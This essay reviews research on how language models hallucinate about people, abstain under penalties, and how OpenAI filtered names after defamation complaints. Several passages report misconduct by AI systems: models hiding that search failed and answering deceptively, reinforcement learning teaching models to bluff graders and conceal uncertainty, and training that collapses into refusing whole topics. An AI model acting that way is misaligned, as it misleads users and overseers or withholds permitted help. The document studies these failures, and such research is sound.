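A model that can abstain can avoid errors without violating the bound, because abstaining raises δ. Suppose it answers every birthday question it has information about and replies "I don't know" to the other 20%. It makes no errors, but the training text would have given a date in those cases. This mismatch raises δ to 0.20, which cancels out the singleton rate. In effect, the bound sets a minimum for errors and extra abstentions combined, so a model that has only memorized its text must either get about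 a fifth of the birthdays wrong or leave them unanswered. Post-training can replace the wrong answers with abstentions if the model can distinguish a birthday it has seen from one it hasn't.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of its claims about people are false. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where a minimal test is whether the average forecast matches how often it rains. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance every day passes this test if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. To know when to abstain, a model has to be less confident in its false claims than in its true ones. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 passed a stricter test on multiple-choice questions, with probabilities that closely matched its accuracy at each level of confidence. The match was worse afterward.

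### OpenAI's tests on people

OpenAI's PersonQA benchmark consists of questions about people and publicly available facts about them. The company has published results in several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The GPT-4.5 figures come from a newsletter article, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, and the April 2025 figures from Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. The rest come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with downloadable weights. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

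| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o1, April 2025 | – | 16% | – |
| o3, April 2025 | – | 33% | – |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | – | 48% | – |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| o3 with web search, July 2025 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
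| ChatGPT agent with web search, July 2025 | 94% | 4% | 1% |

The reasoning model o3 was wrong about twice as often as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims as well as more false ones. Error rates from different system cards are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI sometimes retests newer versions of a model under the same name. The error rate reported for o4-mini fell from 48% to 36% between April and August.

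The last column shows that, in the August card, the three models gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to between 21% and 31% of the PersonQA questions, which are about people. On SimpleQA, the benchmark of general facts, the share was only 2% to 5%. This difference is surprising because the models were also right more often on PersonQA, so its questions were apparently easier for them.

One explanation is that the models detect gaps in their knowledge about people better than gaps in their knowledge about other subjects. Another is that OpenAI had trained them to be cautious with questions about people, perhaps for privacy reasons, which would be a mild form of topic-level refusal. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because nobody reported whether the models would have answered the skipped questions correctly. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right only half the time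 and gpt-oss-20b less than a quarter of the time.

The August 2025 figures are the newest PersonQA results in this series. The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. But the cards don't separate errors about people from other errors.

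OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does include a different test on people. Models wrote biographies of notable individuals, and a second model split each biography into claims and checked them on the web. Without search, about 24% of o3's claims were false, against about 4% for gpt-5-thinking. Error rates were much lower on the test's other topics, concepts and objects, at 6% to 8% for o3 and between 1% and 2% for gpt-5-thinking.

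An error rate of 4% is still high for a biography, since one with 30 claims would contain about one falsehood on average. The measure also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model could improve its score by leaving out low-confidence claims. A better score would be good evidence of calibrated abstention if OpenAI had also reported how many true claims each biography contained.

### Famous scientists and obscure ones

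Several studies cited in *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models invent more about subjects that appear less often in their training text. *PhantomBench* tests nonexistent concepts and finds that models treat them much like rare ones. If that also holds for people, a developer could easily test a model's caution about private individuals by asking about invented ones, since any specific answer would be an error. It would also mean that a model has trouble distinguishing a nonexistent person from one who rarely appears in its training text, although it should usually abstain on both.

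*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested the effect of fame using 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. When at least one of the candidates was among the most famous 1%, the GPT model at its highest reasoning setting chose wrongly 5% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. For DeepSeek at a low setting, the figures were 28% and 38%. All eight settings tested showed the same pattern.

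Models were wrong less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude's error rate at a low setting was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. The study attributes the errors to particular associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution, award or field, which can override the condition in the question that decides the answer.

Even the obscure scientists in this test have careers that somebody wrote about. PersonQA relies on publicly available facts, and the biographies are of notable people. The measurements therefore cover private individuals least, although these people would find it easiest to win a defamation suit. A model's own knowledge is probably worse for them.

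### Recognizing a name

There is direct evidence that models contain such a signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some with a recognizable meaning. They found patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it can recall facts about.

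The researchers artificially strengthened these patterns to test whether they affect the model's answers. When they strengthened the pattern for an unknown name, the model refused questions about names it knew. Strengthening the pattern for a known name made it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns seem to work partly by disrupting how the model carries facts about a name forward to the point where it writes the answer.

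The researchers trained their tool on the base model, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version. The signal apparently formed during pretraining, and post-training then linked it to refusals. Developers who want calibrated abstention may therefore not have to teach a model to recognize its ignorance from scratch.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declined questions about people. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan's, activated patterns that suppressed this default, while an invented name, Michael Batkin, left it in place. But when the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. They suggested that recognizing Karpathy's name had switched off the default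 even though the model did not know the answer.

Relying on name recognition is a serious weakness, because a model can recognize a person's name and still make the kind of false claim about them that creates legal liability. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three wrong titles with three wrong years. ChatGPT's answer, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", was plausible for Kalai. A model with no information about Kalai might have declined to answer, but partial information was enough to produce a convincing guess.

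The scientist study complicates this account because famous names produced fewer errors. If recognizing a name were the main cause of errors, one would expect famous names to produce more. The two findings are compatible if errors are most likely for people whom a model recognizes but has little information about. Neither study tested this directly.

Misleading associations may matter more for defamation. Lemley and Brian Hood each had a real connection to the subject of ChatGPT's false accusation against him. Lemley writes about trade secrets, and Hood had helped to expose the bribery. A signal that only indicates whether the model has information about Hood would not have stopped the false claim, because the model evidently had some but got his relationship to the crime wrong.

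### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

A developer can also detect uncertainty by comparing a model's answers to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, whereas a model that has learned Einstein's birthday should give the same one each time. Researchers measure this variation with semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers have the same meaning and high when they don't. Developers can use it without access to the model's internal activity or the correct answer, which makes it attractive for checking claims about obscure people.

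Measuring a model's uncertainty doesn't reveal a false claim when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) collected cases in which models gave a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise answer correctly. Most of the models tested produced more than 1,000 such cases. In some cases, the wrong answer had a high probability and low semantic entropy (repeated answers had much the same meaning), so a filter based on either measure would have missed it. The questions were about general knowledge, but a false association between a person and a scandal could plausibly be just as stable.

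In other cases, a model expresses doubt in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 card warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to bluff a fallible grader even when its reasoning indicates uncertainty. The GPT-5.6 card predicts 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty in ChatGPT than with GPT-5.5. A company could check the reasoning for doubt before releasing an answer, but this would only work when the doubt appears in the reasoning.

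### Looking people up

Web search improves the results far more than any of these internal signals. In the PersonQA table, o3's error rate fell from 33% without search to 2% with it. In the biography test, search cut o3's error rate from about 24% to 6% and gpt-5-thinking's from about 4% to 1%. Search also removed most of the gap between o3's error rates on biographies and on concepts and objects, where its rate with search was about 5%.

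The effect on legal costs would be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a right answer earns 5 cents, a tenth of the wrong answers are defamatory, and each defamatory answer costs $5. With o4-mini's August results, a company that released every answer would lose about $163. With the results for o3 with search, it would make about $36 before paying for the searches, and it would have no reason to refuse questions about people until a defamatory answer cost about $20.

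These results are for people with a public record. At such low error rates, the scoring also becomes uncertain. OpenAI found cases in SimpleQA where a more thorough search revealed possible mistakes in the answer key, including some where Wikipedia may have been wrong.

Search creates a different problem for private individuals, because it can return accurate records about someone else with the same name. Suppose 20 people named Daniel Reyes live in a state, and one of them has a fraud conviction. A user asks about Daniel Reyes the roofer, and the search returns a roofing website and an accurate court report. If the model combines them, it accuses the roofer of a crime that another Daniel Reyes probably committed. Based on the name alone, the chance that the report is about the roofer is 1 in 20. Even if a matching town reduced the candidates to two, the chance would be one half, far below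 the 99% that a $5 penalty requires.

The signals inside the model are little help here, because the model has attached a conviction to the wrong person. The name is familiar from the search results, and repeated attempts may all produce the same answer because they use the same pages. The model's confidence that the conviction happened is also high, and justified.

Before showing a claim to the user, a model can check that the source page supports the claim and that the page is about the same person. Checking only for support would have caught the Munich error, which confused different firms, but not the accusation against the roofer, because the court report does contain the conviction. Confirming that the person is the same may require an age, an employer or a middle name that neither the user nor the page supplies, and in that case the model should abstain.

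Search can also fail altogether, as it did when ChatGPT could not open the court filing about Mark Walters. OpenAI has since tested what its models do when it disables their browsing tools or makes them return errors. In the GPT-5 system card, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of these tests and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. On a similar test in 2026, GPT-6 Astra failed to disclose that search was unavailable a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models made these errors by ignoring a failed search, which is about the clearest warning a model can get.

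### "Has this person been accused of fraud?"

Users often name the accusation themselves, as in the Munich searches. A user who asks whether a landlord has been accused of fraud supplies both the name and the crime, and the model only has to connect them.

The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Suppose users ask this about 1,000 private individuals, of whom 10 have been accused, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time for both groups. It will correctly identify nine or ten of the accused and wrongly accuse about 50 of the others, so only about 16% of its accusations will be true. For 99% of them to be true, it could wrongly accuse only about one in 10,000 of the people who had not been accused. The task is easier if users ask mainly about people they have reason to suspect, but even if 300 of the 1,000 had been accused, only 89% of the model's accusations would be true.

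A model that seems very accurate on general questions about people could therefore still be dangerous on leading questions about accusations. Benchmarks of biographical facts would miss this, because they rarely ask about things that never happened. The nearest evidence in OpenAI's system cards comes from AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. Those questions are not specifically about accusations, and newer models may do better, but a model needs to abstain on far more than half of leading questions.

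A model's internal signals seem reliable enough to help determine whether it should state a well-documented person's employer or field of work, but not whether it should make an accusation. An accusation should require a source that supports it and clearly identifies the same person. A model built this way would withhold some true accusations because it couldn't find a source, so even a careful developer's model would come close to refusing all accusations when a search found nothing.

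## Do models abstain sensibly when wrong answers are penalized?

A developer that expects to pay for false claims can tell the model in the prompt how many points a wrong answer loses, subtract those points from the reward in training, or leave the model unchanged and have a separate program withhold any answer that seems too likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on trivia and mathematics. These experiments are the closest thing to a controlled test of what liability would do, because no lawsuit changes the penalty for an error while holding everything else fixed.

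### Two models that abstain equally often

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing which questions to skip. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions about people. Each would get 700 right and 300 wrong if it had to answer everything, and each abstains on 400.

| | Selective model | Indiscriminate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers withheld | 150 | 280 |
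| Wrong answers withheld | 250 | 120 |
| Right answers given | 550 | 420 |
| Wrong answers given | 50 | 180 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 92% | 70% |

Both models answer 60% of the questions, so their abstention rates don't distinguish them. But the indiscriminate model's answers are no more accurate than if it had answered everything, so its choice of when to abstain is no better than random. If, as before, a right answer earns 5 cents, a defamatory one loses $5, and one wrong answer in ten is defamatory, the selective model earns $2.50 and the indiscriminate one loses $69.

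To fill in the top two rows, an evaluator has to know what the model would have answered. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let the model answer or abstain, then asked for its best guess if it abstained. They used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. When told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions. It withheld 88% of the errors it would have made, but also more than half of its right answers. Given the same instruction, the much smaller Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

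A longer prompt worked better. It included a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome and principles such as making no assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and keeping 81% of its right ones. When Zong and colleagues removed the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and its abstentions became less selective.

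Comparing two models is harder when they answer different numbers of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and a bold one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The bold model gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. To learn which is better at abstaining, an evaluator can rank the bold model's answers by confidence, keep only the top 5%, and compare their accuracy with the cautious model's. The bold model might also reach 99%, in which case the two differ only in how readily they answer.

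### A stated threshold that models ignore

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the confidence threshold t in each question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models follow it. The main test covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of post-training). They answered 500 short questions, half from PopQA and half from TriviaQA. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t. It also gave the scores as t for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the exam rule on a different scale.

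With the threshold t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. The threshold had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it makes the penalty for a wrong answer nine times as large.

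| Average abstention | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose, when it should have risen. On 13.5% of the questions, and 40% for the worst model version, the model declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one, which a model following the rule would never do. Changing the wording affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At the same threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and permitting "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55%.

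A model already abstaining on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. Four other models had much more room, since they abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A more serious objection is that the models may have been right to abstain so much. When the final version of OLMo 3 had to answer the 483 questions it treated as too doubtful, it got only 32% of them right, so at any of these thresholds it would score better by declining them all than by answering them all. But some of those answers were worth giving. Using a better estimate of confidence, Moon could answer 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, on average across the models, with 71% accuracy.

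Models might also fail because they can't estimate their own chance of being right. To separate this from a failure to apply the rule, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them partly relied on their own estimate instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully separate the two causes. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but even they barely changed their abstention when deciding about their own answers.

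### Do larger models respond?

Models mostly did not abstain sensibly in the two broadest tests of stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, 11 models almost never abstained on school mathematics, medical exams or graduate-level science, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Models built for long reasoning did no better. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used penalties from 0.1 to 100 and included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the models usually got wrong. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

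In other tests, reported in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But according to Moon, all four scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than a model that never answered would have.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied how models decide whether to abstain. They turned 1,000 short factual questions into multiple choice and measured each model's confidence before offering it the option to abstain. Low confidence predicted later abstention about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the question's topic. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, artificially strengthening the internal confidence signal reduced abstention and weakening it increased abstention, which shows that the signal helps cause the decision.

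Models also abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues told them to use a higher confidence threshold, but the thresholds they applied didn't match the ones they were given. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to do so only if its confidence was below 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o had little reason to abstain.

*I-CALM* shows that models are far from calculating which reply would score best. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, a model should answer when it is at least 70% sure. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves that threshold to 99.4%, yet GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers under the small penalty and 47% under the large one. When Zong and colleagues instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, it withheld 78% of them. It still gave 68% of its right answers, although abstaining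 on everything would have earned far more. GPT-5 mini seems to respond to a larger reward for abstaining, but hardly at all to a larger penalty for errors.

### When no answer is right, or some errors are worse

When a user asks which crime a landlord committed, the question may have no right answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested a similar problem by deleting the correct option from multiple-choice math questions. They looked only at questions that a model had reliably solved when the correct option was there. GPT-5 mini still chose a wrong option about 13% of the time, whether the penalty was half a point or 2 points. Abstaining is the best reply here at any penalty, so this lack of change reflects less badly on the model than it did in the other tests. The wording of the instructions again made a large difference. Warning the model that all the options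 might be wrong cut GPT-5 mini's bad choices from 23.5% to 12.8%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 31% to 9%.

Liability also carries larger penalties for some errors than for others, as does the benchmark *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It has 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half are unanswerable, so a model should decline them. Language models judged which errors would be worse, and their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

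They also charge for refusing a question that has an answer, because the user then has to seek help elsewhere. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error costs L and a needless refusal costs C, a model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, a model needs 90% confidence to justify answering when refusals carry no penalty, but only 70% when each needless refusal carries a penalty of 2. A company that loses customers through refusals therefore has a reason to tolerate more errors, even under the same law.

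Lei and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and scored each model from 0 to 1. A plain hint about refusing improved all four scores. Asking the model to consider the risk of each question before answering helped less consistently. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 0.61 to 0.75 and Luna's from 0.63 to 0.64, but did not noticeably improve Qwen3.7 Plus's. This is discouraging for developers who hope that adding "be careful with accusations" to the prompt will be enough.

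More reasoning didn't reliably help either. At its highest reasoning setting, Luna answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it declined 63% of the unanswerable ones, down from 79%.

### Training with a penalty

Putting the penalty into the training reward has a much larger effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about who is lying, with penalties from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

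The same method worked on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

With a penalty of 1, the model abstained very selectively, giving up about one right answer for every five errors it avoided. When the penalty rose from 1 to 10, it gave up about seven right answers for each further error avoided. That was still worthwhile at 10 points per error, but if the training left the model's mathematical ability unchanged, roughly three-quarters of the answers it withheld at the higher penalty would have been right. A calibrated model can be expected to withhold many right answers when errors are heavily penalized. At the 99% threshold that a $5 penalty implies for accusations, even an ideal model would withhold mostly true accusations,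 and an outside observer could easily mistake it for a model that refuses the topic.

Training can also teach a model to state its confidence as a number, leaving the decision whether to answer for later. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, using scoring rules that reward it most for reporting its true chance of being right. On hard mathematics problems, its gain in the ratio of right answers to hallucinations was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. On factual questions, which were not part of its training, its stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer correctly. That suggests some of the skill carries over between subjects, which matters for statements about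 people because nobody can supply checked answers about everyone.

### Models that learn to answer nothing

The puzzle-solving model abstained on every puzzle when the penalty was 20. When the penalty was 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, and this rate did not fall to 10% until step 300.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of collapse in training runs that begin with a negative average reward. If answering loses points on average and abstaining scores 0, the model can improve its score fastest by abstaining on everything. Once it almost never answers, it has hardly any answers from which to learn that some would have earned points. Developers usually add a reward term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but the effect of that term also fades.

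Under the exam rule, a model that answers everything and is right 70% of the time starts with an average score below zero once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. In the earlier figures, a defamatory claim cost 100 times what a right answer earned. At that penalty, only a model that is already right more than 99% of the time would start above zero. A developer that set the training penalty to match its expected legal costs could therefore end up with a model that makes no claims about people, without having chosen that policy. A smaller penalty could avoid this, but it would understate the developer's legal costs.

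A weakness of less extreme penalties is that changing them may have little effect on how often a model answers. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with three different rewards for abstaining. The confidence level above which the model should answer ranged from 25% to 75%, yet the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

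Getting one model to adjust to several penalties is even harder. When the training in *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a different penalty in each prompt, abstention varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when either version was asked to reply in a few words, it answered about 93% of the questions at 0.75. If deployed models behaved the same way, a user who asked for a short answer could accidentally remove a company's legal protection.

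### A separate model that checks the answers

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training the answering model with training a checker. They used Qwen3-14B, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

Terven and colleagues trained the answering model in four ways, three times each. Compared with a prompt alone, all four reduced errors from 43% of answers to between 22% and 31%, but they also cut coverage from 79% to between 28% and 46%. The differences between the methods were inconsistent. Raising the stated threshold reduced coverage by only about 2 percentage points in the two versions for which they report the change.

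They suggest this may be because this kind of training compares several replies to the same question and rewards those that score higher than the others. In their scoring, a higher threshold lowers the score of every answer by the same amount. If none of the sampled replies abstains, the ranking stays the same and the model learns nothing from the higher penalty for errors.

The checker is a second copy of the model that is given a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, it did better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The checker let through 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong, while the filter let through 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, 43% of the answers the checker let through were wrong, and never answering would have scored higher.

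Zhang and colleagues also doubt that penalties in training teach models much about when to abstain. TruthRL made fewer errors than a simple filter at equal coverage, but a model can do that either by withholding more of its wrong answers or by having fewer to withhold. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, about the same as the 84.6% for a strong filter based on semantic entropy. On average, its advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a small classifier that judges each answer from the model's internal activity. At equal coverage, this combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average.

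*Honesty over Accuracy* reports the opposite result for mathematics, where models trained for a single high penalty did better than a threshold applied to another model's stated confidence. Both findings may hold, because stated confidence is a different signal from internal activity, and a model can abandon a long problem partway through. The trivia results seem the better guide for short facts about people.

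### How to recalibrate a confidence score

A filter outside the model needs a confidence score to compare with the threshold t. Moon gets this score by showing the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asking whether the answer is true or false, and recording the probability the model gives to "true". This raw score is usually much too high. When a filter used it without correction, OLMo 3 scored far worse than it would have by never answering.

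Recalibration replaces the raw score with a measured success rate. The developer takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong and checks how often those with each raw score were right. If the model gives many answers a score of 0.95 and 60% of them are right, the filter treats 0.95 as 0.60. It shows an answer only if the corrected score exceeds the threshold t. This doesn't require retraining, so a company could raise the threshold the day after an expensive verdict.

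With the correction measured on the same kinds of questions, coverage followed the threshold in a way that it never did with a prompt.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered | Of those, right | Outside threshold: answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At 0.5, the outside threshold was clearly better because it allowed many answers that were worth giving. At 0.75, the two were too close to tell apart, and at 0.9 neither did much better than never answering.

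The correction worked much less well on unfamiliar questions. When Moon measured it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with t at 0.75, the filter let through 29% of the answers. It scored below both the "I abstain" line and complete silence, so fewer than three-quarters of those answers were right. This is probably because PopQA has more obscure subjects, on which answers with the same raw score are less often right. If, for example, answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on trivia but 55% of the time on obscure subjects, a filter tuned on trivia will show them all at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon measured the correction on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the filter was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line with t at 0.5.

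A developer that tuned its filter on famous people and applied it to private individuals would risk the worse version of this mistake. It could avoid this by first checking answers about private individuals. For OLMo 3, 100 checked answers were too few for the filter to do better than abstaining on every question at 0.75, but 200 were enough. That is a small number, although someone would have to find out the truth about each person.

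Using models' stated confidence without correcting it is risky, even with strong models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* applied its outside rule to uncorrected confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the rule raised GPT-5 mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better.

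### From test scores to lawsuits

Courts hold developers liable, and developers choose how to respond. Stating a penalty in the prompt is the cheapest response, and its failure doesn't rule out the others. A developer can still use training or a filter, and both can produce selective abstention on questions with known answers. The experiments don't test whether developers would pay for either. Most also used small open models, whose training researchers could change, and a large developer may well get better results.

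Few of the tests have much to do with harmful claims about people. Some trivia questions concern people, but none of these studies reports separate results for accusations. Their penalties for wrong answers also vary at most by question, whereas liability under defamation law depends on what the answer says, because only a false accusation can incur it. A model trained with penalties that follow defamation law might call everyone innocent, much like the model Henderson and colleagues warn about, which only praises people. To test this, researchers would need to penalize only false accusations in training, then count how often the model wrongly calls guilty people innocent.

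Training might also teach a model to refuse by topic. Moon found that the trained OLMo 3 chose which questions to decline no better than a rule based on which questions were hard for other models. It had apparently learned to recognize questions that are generally hard, rather than the ones it would itself get wrong. If most of the expensive errors concern private individuals, a model could similarly learn to recognize questions about private individuals and decline them all.

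The two-step test from *I-CALM* could show whether a model is avoiding a topic. An evaluator would ask about people the model can usually describe accurately, demand a best guess after each abstention, and check the guesses. If nearly all of them are correct, the model is avoiding the topic. The test doesn't work on a name filter, because the filter blocks the guess too.

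## What companies changed after false claims about people

In November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not output the name David Mayer. It showed an error message and ended the conversation instead. People soon found five more names that had the same effect, and at least two of them belonged to men who had complained about ChatGPT's false statements.

After their models made false claims about people, Google removed a model from one of its websites and Meta settled a lawsuit. Other people have complained that nothing changed. The companies have explained little, so most accounts of their reasons are guesses by outsiders.

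### Seven blocked names and one lawsuit

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the error to a hard-coded name filter. The filter affected the consumer version of ChatGPT but not the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The table lists the names, the later case of the cartoonist Ted Rall, and Mark Walters, whose name did not trigger the filter even though he was suing OpenAI at the time.

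| Name | Known history with ChatGPT | Did ChatGPT block the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false bribery story | Yes, probably from spring 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote about a false harassment story, never sued | Yes |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data on him | Yes |
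| Ted Rall, cartoonist | Wrote an op-ed about being libeled | Yes, by his own account |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint | Yes |
| David Faber, television anchor | No known complaint | Yes |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | No known complaint | Until early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters, radio host | Sued for defamation | No |

Only Hood's case has good evidence about the cause. He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and Ars Technica reports that the company agreed within that time to filter out the false statements. Hood dropped his legal threat only in 2024, so the agreement may not have fully settled the matter. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that about a month after Hood threatened to sue, a reader noticed that his name broke ChatGPT. OpenAI's filter stopped every statement about him, including true ones.

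The evidence for why OpenAI blocked Turley's name is more circumstantial. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) recounts how the chatbot invented a harassment claim against him arising from a trip to Alaska that never happened, and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. He wrote about it publicly, and OpenAI never contacted him. He infers that the company blocked his name because of the false story and blocked the others' names for similar reasons. That is plausible for Turley, but Techdirt knew of no complaint from Zittrain and found that nobody seemed to know why Faber's name was blocked.

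### Does anyone know why?

Ars Technica said in a headline that it knew why ChatGPT stopped at these names. Techdirt objected that the article offered much the same speculation as others had. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in Techdirt's comments that the filter dates from the agreement with Hood and exists to prevent false claims about people. He added that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting.

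Edwards's claim about Hood is well supported. But he calls complaints only the "likely" reason the other names were blocked, and OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm it. Techdirt's explanation, that blocking names is the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, is also an inference.

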